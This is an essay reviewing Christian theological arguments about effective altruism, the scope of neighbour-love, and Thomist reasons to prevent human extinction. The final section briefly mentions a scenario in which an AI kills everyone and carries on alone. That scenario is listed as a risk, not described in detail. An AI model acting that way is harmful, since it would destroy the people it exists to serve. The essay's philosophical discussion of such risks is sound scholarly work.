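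This reading seems to favour people nearby, and Christians can cite a tradition in support. Aquinas described an order of charity in which closer relationships generally come first. In 2015 a prominent Polish politician appealed to this order to oppose relocating refugees to Poland, putting family first, then the nation, then others.

Synowiec answers that distant strangers are now easier to help. A donor once had to travel to a stranger or send someone, and often did not know what would help. Now news of distant needs arrives at once, donors can send money in a few clicks, and randomised trials show which kinds of aid work. Millions of people are also rich by historical standards. Even the less demanding reading therefore covers everyone now alive.

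The argument is useful because it starts from a premise that a sceptic about universal love might accept. But a donor can't help everyone within reach, and the reading gives no guidance on whether to help a cousin or a stranger abroad first, since it makes both equally neighbours. Aquinas gives part of an answer in a passage that Synowiec quotes, which allows a stranger in extreme need to come before one's own father if the father's need is less urgent.

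Synowiec argues that animals are not neighbours in the parable's sense, since Jesus would have been teaching something quite new if the victim had been an animal. The parable alone can't settle this, because the victim was also an adult man, and Synowiec rightly treats his age and sex as irrelevant. He relies on the rest of Jesus's teaching to exclude animals. But he thinks Christians can *be* neighbours to animals, whose needs they now understand better and whom they harm through factory farming. Christian reasons might even protect animals where concern about pain would not, as with painless killing.

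Readers describe Synowiec's view of future people differently. In their introduction, the editors say he believes that people in the far future are not neighbours, and that Christians today know too little and can do too little to treat them like neighbours. The economists say in their review that he believes we can be neighbours to them by preventing extinction. Each account is half right. The confusion comes from the chapter itself, because its opening pages support the editors' account and its conclusion supports the reviewers'.

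Synowiec argues that people in the far future are not neighbours, because nobody can identify them or affect them personally, so the command to love one's neighbour as oneself doesn't cover them. Nobody can respond to their particular needs in the way the Samaritan did, either. Synowiec compares trying to do so to great-grandparents sacrificing to preserve a mud hut for descendants who won't want it. But they will predictably need the chance to exist. Christians can be neighbours to future people by preventing human-made catastrophes, and by keeping the church going so that the means of salvation are still there. People who will be born soon are a partial exception. A couple choosing a house can foresee what their future children will need, so those children may already be neighbours.

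Calling existence a need is problematic, because if humanity dies out there will be nobody whose need went unmet. Synowiec's argument is stronger when he cites Pope Francis on solidarity between generations. If each generation protects the next and passes on the duty to do the same, distant generations benefit without anyone having to love people who may never exist.

### A billion lives from a tiny probability

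Effective altruists usually argue from numbers. Riedener imagines a future he calls Flourishing, in which humanity survives for another billion years with ten billion people alive at any time, each living a very good life of 100 years. A billion years is ten million centuries, so this future contains ten million times ten billion, or 10<sup>17</sup>, lives. If a project made this future more likely, and extinction this century less likely, by a millionth of a percentage point (10<sup>-8</sup>), its expected value would be 10<sup>17</sup> × 10<sup>-8</sup> = 10<sup>9</sup> lives, equivalent to saving a billion lives for certain.

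Riedener wants to know whether Christians have reason to care about extinction without relying on this sum. He takes Aquinas as his guide and limits himself to cases in which humanity dies out through its own actions and no other intelligence replaces it. He offers three arguments:

- **Natural law.** Aquinas thought that God's plan for human beings shows in their natural inclinations, which include having and raising children. Individuals may stay celibate, but humanity as a whole has a duty to continue. If it wiped itself out, it would fail in every part of its purpose at once, with no second chance.
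- **Humility.** For Aquinas the gravest sin is pride, which means reaching for powers that belong to God. Decisions over life and death are among them. A species that died from technology it wrongly believed it could control would have made such a decision on an enormous scale.
- **The value of humanity.** Human beings are the only bodily creatures able to know God, and so the only ones made in his image. A utilitarian sees a difference of degree between a world of thriving societies and a world with one contented lizard. For Aquinas the difference is one of kind.

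Aquinas drew conclusions from these ideas that many Christians now reject, such as those about contraception and the use of animals. Riedener argues that looser versions of the ideas still count against self-inflicted extinction. In the published chapter he finds similar thoughts in Kant, who held that human beings exist as ends in themselves and must develop their abilities, so an atheist could accept much of the case.

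The Thomist arguments would apply almost as strongly if humanity had only a few thousand years left rather than a billion, so doubts about the 10<sup>17</sup> figure barely weaken them. But they give no way to calculate how much a small reduction in risk is worth. In these arguments, human survival is valuable for its own sake, whereas Baker's Buddhists value it only as a setting for awakening.

### Would God allow it?

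Riedener doubts that Christians can rely on a loving God to keep humanity from dying out. He notes that believers stop at red lights even if they think every accident has a place in God's plan. He also finds little reassurance in scripture. God promises Noah that no flood will again destroy all life, but Revelation describes nations gathering for war just before earth and heaven disappear.

*A Theologian's Response to Anthropogenic Existential Risk* (Wyg, 2022) takes this further, arguing that Christians shouldn't assume self-inflicted extinction would be the end of the world that God has promised, since it might just be a human failure. Wyg, a Catholic priest then working on a doctorate at Durham University, shared his essay *Called to Share the Father's Love for Humanity's Future* on the EA Forum. He draws on theologians who think the date of the end is not fixed and depends partly on how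 people respond to God, and he notes that early Christians such as Tertullian prayed for its delay. He points out that Aquinas considered a universe without human beings impossible, so anyone who uses Aquinas to warn against extinction has to depart from him here.

A former Catholic objected in the comments that the creeds rule out human extinction, because they say Christ will return to judge the living and the dead, so some people must be alive when he comes. Wyg answered that individuals can fail to live up to God's hopes for them despite providence, and that a species might too. The commenter thought the cases differed, because Scripture teaches that some individuals will be lost but says outright that Christ will find people living.

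That is a strong reply for Christians who read the creeds literally, but it guarantees only that somebody will survive. A nuclear war or engineered plague could kill almost everyone without contradicting the creeds, so these believers still have good reason to prevent such disasters. They lose only the special argument about extinction itself.

### Why Riedener calls it a perfect negative duty

The doctrine of double effect, which goes back to Aquinas, sometimes permits people to cause a harm that they foresee but don't intend, such as killing an attacker in self-defence. Nobody building a risky technology intends to end humanity, but Riedener points out that the doctrine also requires the good to be in proportion to the harm, with no safer way to achieve it. A driver who speeds over a pedestrian crossing to be on time for a meeting can't plead good intentions. Riedener thinks that carrying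 on with new technology without research on risks and better safety measures fails the test in the same way, because these precautions would sacrifice little of what the technology promises.

Aquinas says little about unlikely harms, and what he does say doesn't help Riedener's argument. He holds that bad consequences which follow only rarely and by accident do not make an act worse. Riedener rejects this because throwing stones off a cliff is wrong even if they hit someone only 5 per cent of the time. He suggests reading the doctrine in terms of expected value, a concept Aquinas lacked. The correction is sensible, but it brings back part of the utilitarian's method, and the argument relies more on that method and less on Aquinas as the risk gets smaller.

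Aquinas also taught that people should love those closest to them most, which seems to put the local poor ahead of distant generations. Riedener answers that this ranking applies to charity, whereas reducing extinction risk is a perfect negative duty. A negative duty is a duty not to do something, such as killing, and a perfect duty is one that nobody can fulfil by doing good elsewhere. Distance in time makes no difference to such duties, since setting a trap that will kill someone in a thousand years is as wrong as setting one that will kill next month. On this view, Christians have reason to reduce the risk even if that leaves much less for traditional charity, but they may not lie, steal or kill to do it.

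This step works well for those who create the danger. A laboratory that engineers viruses has a duty of care that donations can't replace, just as a driver who gives to the poor must still check her brakes. The step works much less well for a nurse who has no part in such research. If she gives money to make the laboratory safer, she is protecting people from what others do. That looks like ordinary beneficence, to which Aquinas's ranking applies again.

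Riedener avoids this problem by treating humanity as a single agent, so that extinction would be something "we" do. He acknowledges that he is asking what humanity ought to do, not what each individual ought to do. Yet he concludes that Christians have strong reasons to donate to risk reduction, without explaining how a duty of the whole species becomes a duty of one donor. Citizens who vote for governments with nuclear weapons may share some of the responsibility, but how much is unclear.

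The duty is also less absolute than it sounds. Deciding how much care is due requires weighing a technology's benefits against its dangers, as the conditions of double effect require. So Riedener's argument supports a firm duty not to be reckless, but it doesn't show that reducing risk further always comes before feeding the hungry.

People may not act on a duty even when the argument for it is sound. In *Motivation from Joseph Ratzinger's Eschatological Realism for Protecting Humanity's Future*, Wygnanski (2024) looks for a motive in the theology of Ratzinger, who became Pope Benedict XVI. According to the article's summary, theories based on empathy, utility or duty break down when they have to connect people acting now with the welfare of a distant future. If that is right, Riedener's case needs something besides duty to persuade people to make sacrifices.

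### Asteroids and artificial successors

Riedener thinks letting an asteroid destroy humanity would probably be a serious failure, though perhaps not as grave as self-destruction. He doesn't examine catastrophes that humanity would survive, such as a long period of misery.

He finds replacement by artificial intelligence harder to judge. If humans turned themselves into a non-human AI, they might fail in their purpose, because the species would end, or fulfil it by perfecting their ingenuity. The change might be an act of pride or a proper use of their abilities. The universe might lose its most valuable part or gain a more perfect form of reason.

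Riedener considers only extinction without a successor, so he also sets aside the scenario in which an AI kills everyone and carries on alone, although he lists AI among the dangers and AI safety among the remedies. His arguments from natural law and humility would still count against that outcome. His argument from humanity's special value might not, because Aquinas based that value on the capacity to know God, and Riedener does not say whether a machine could have that capacity.
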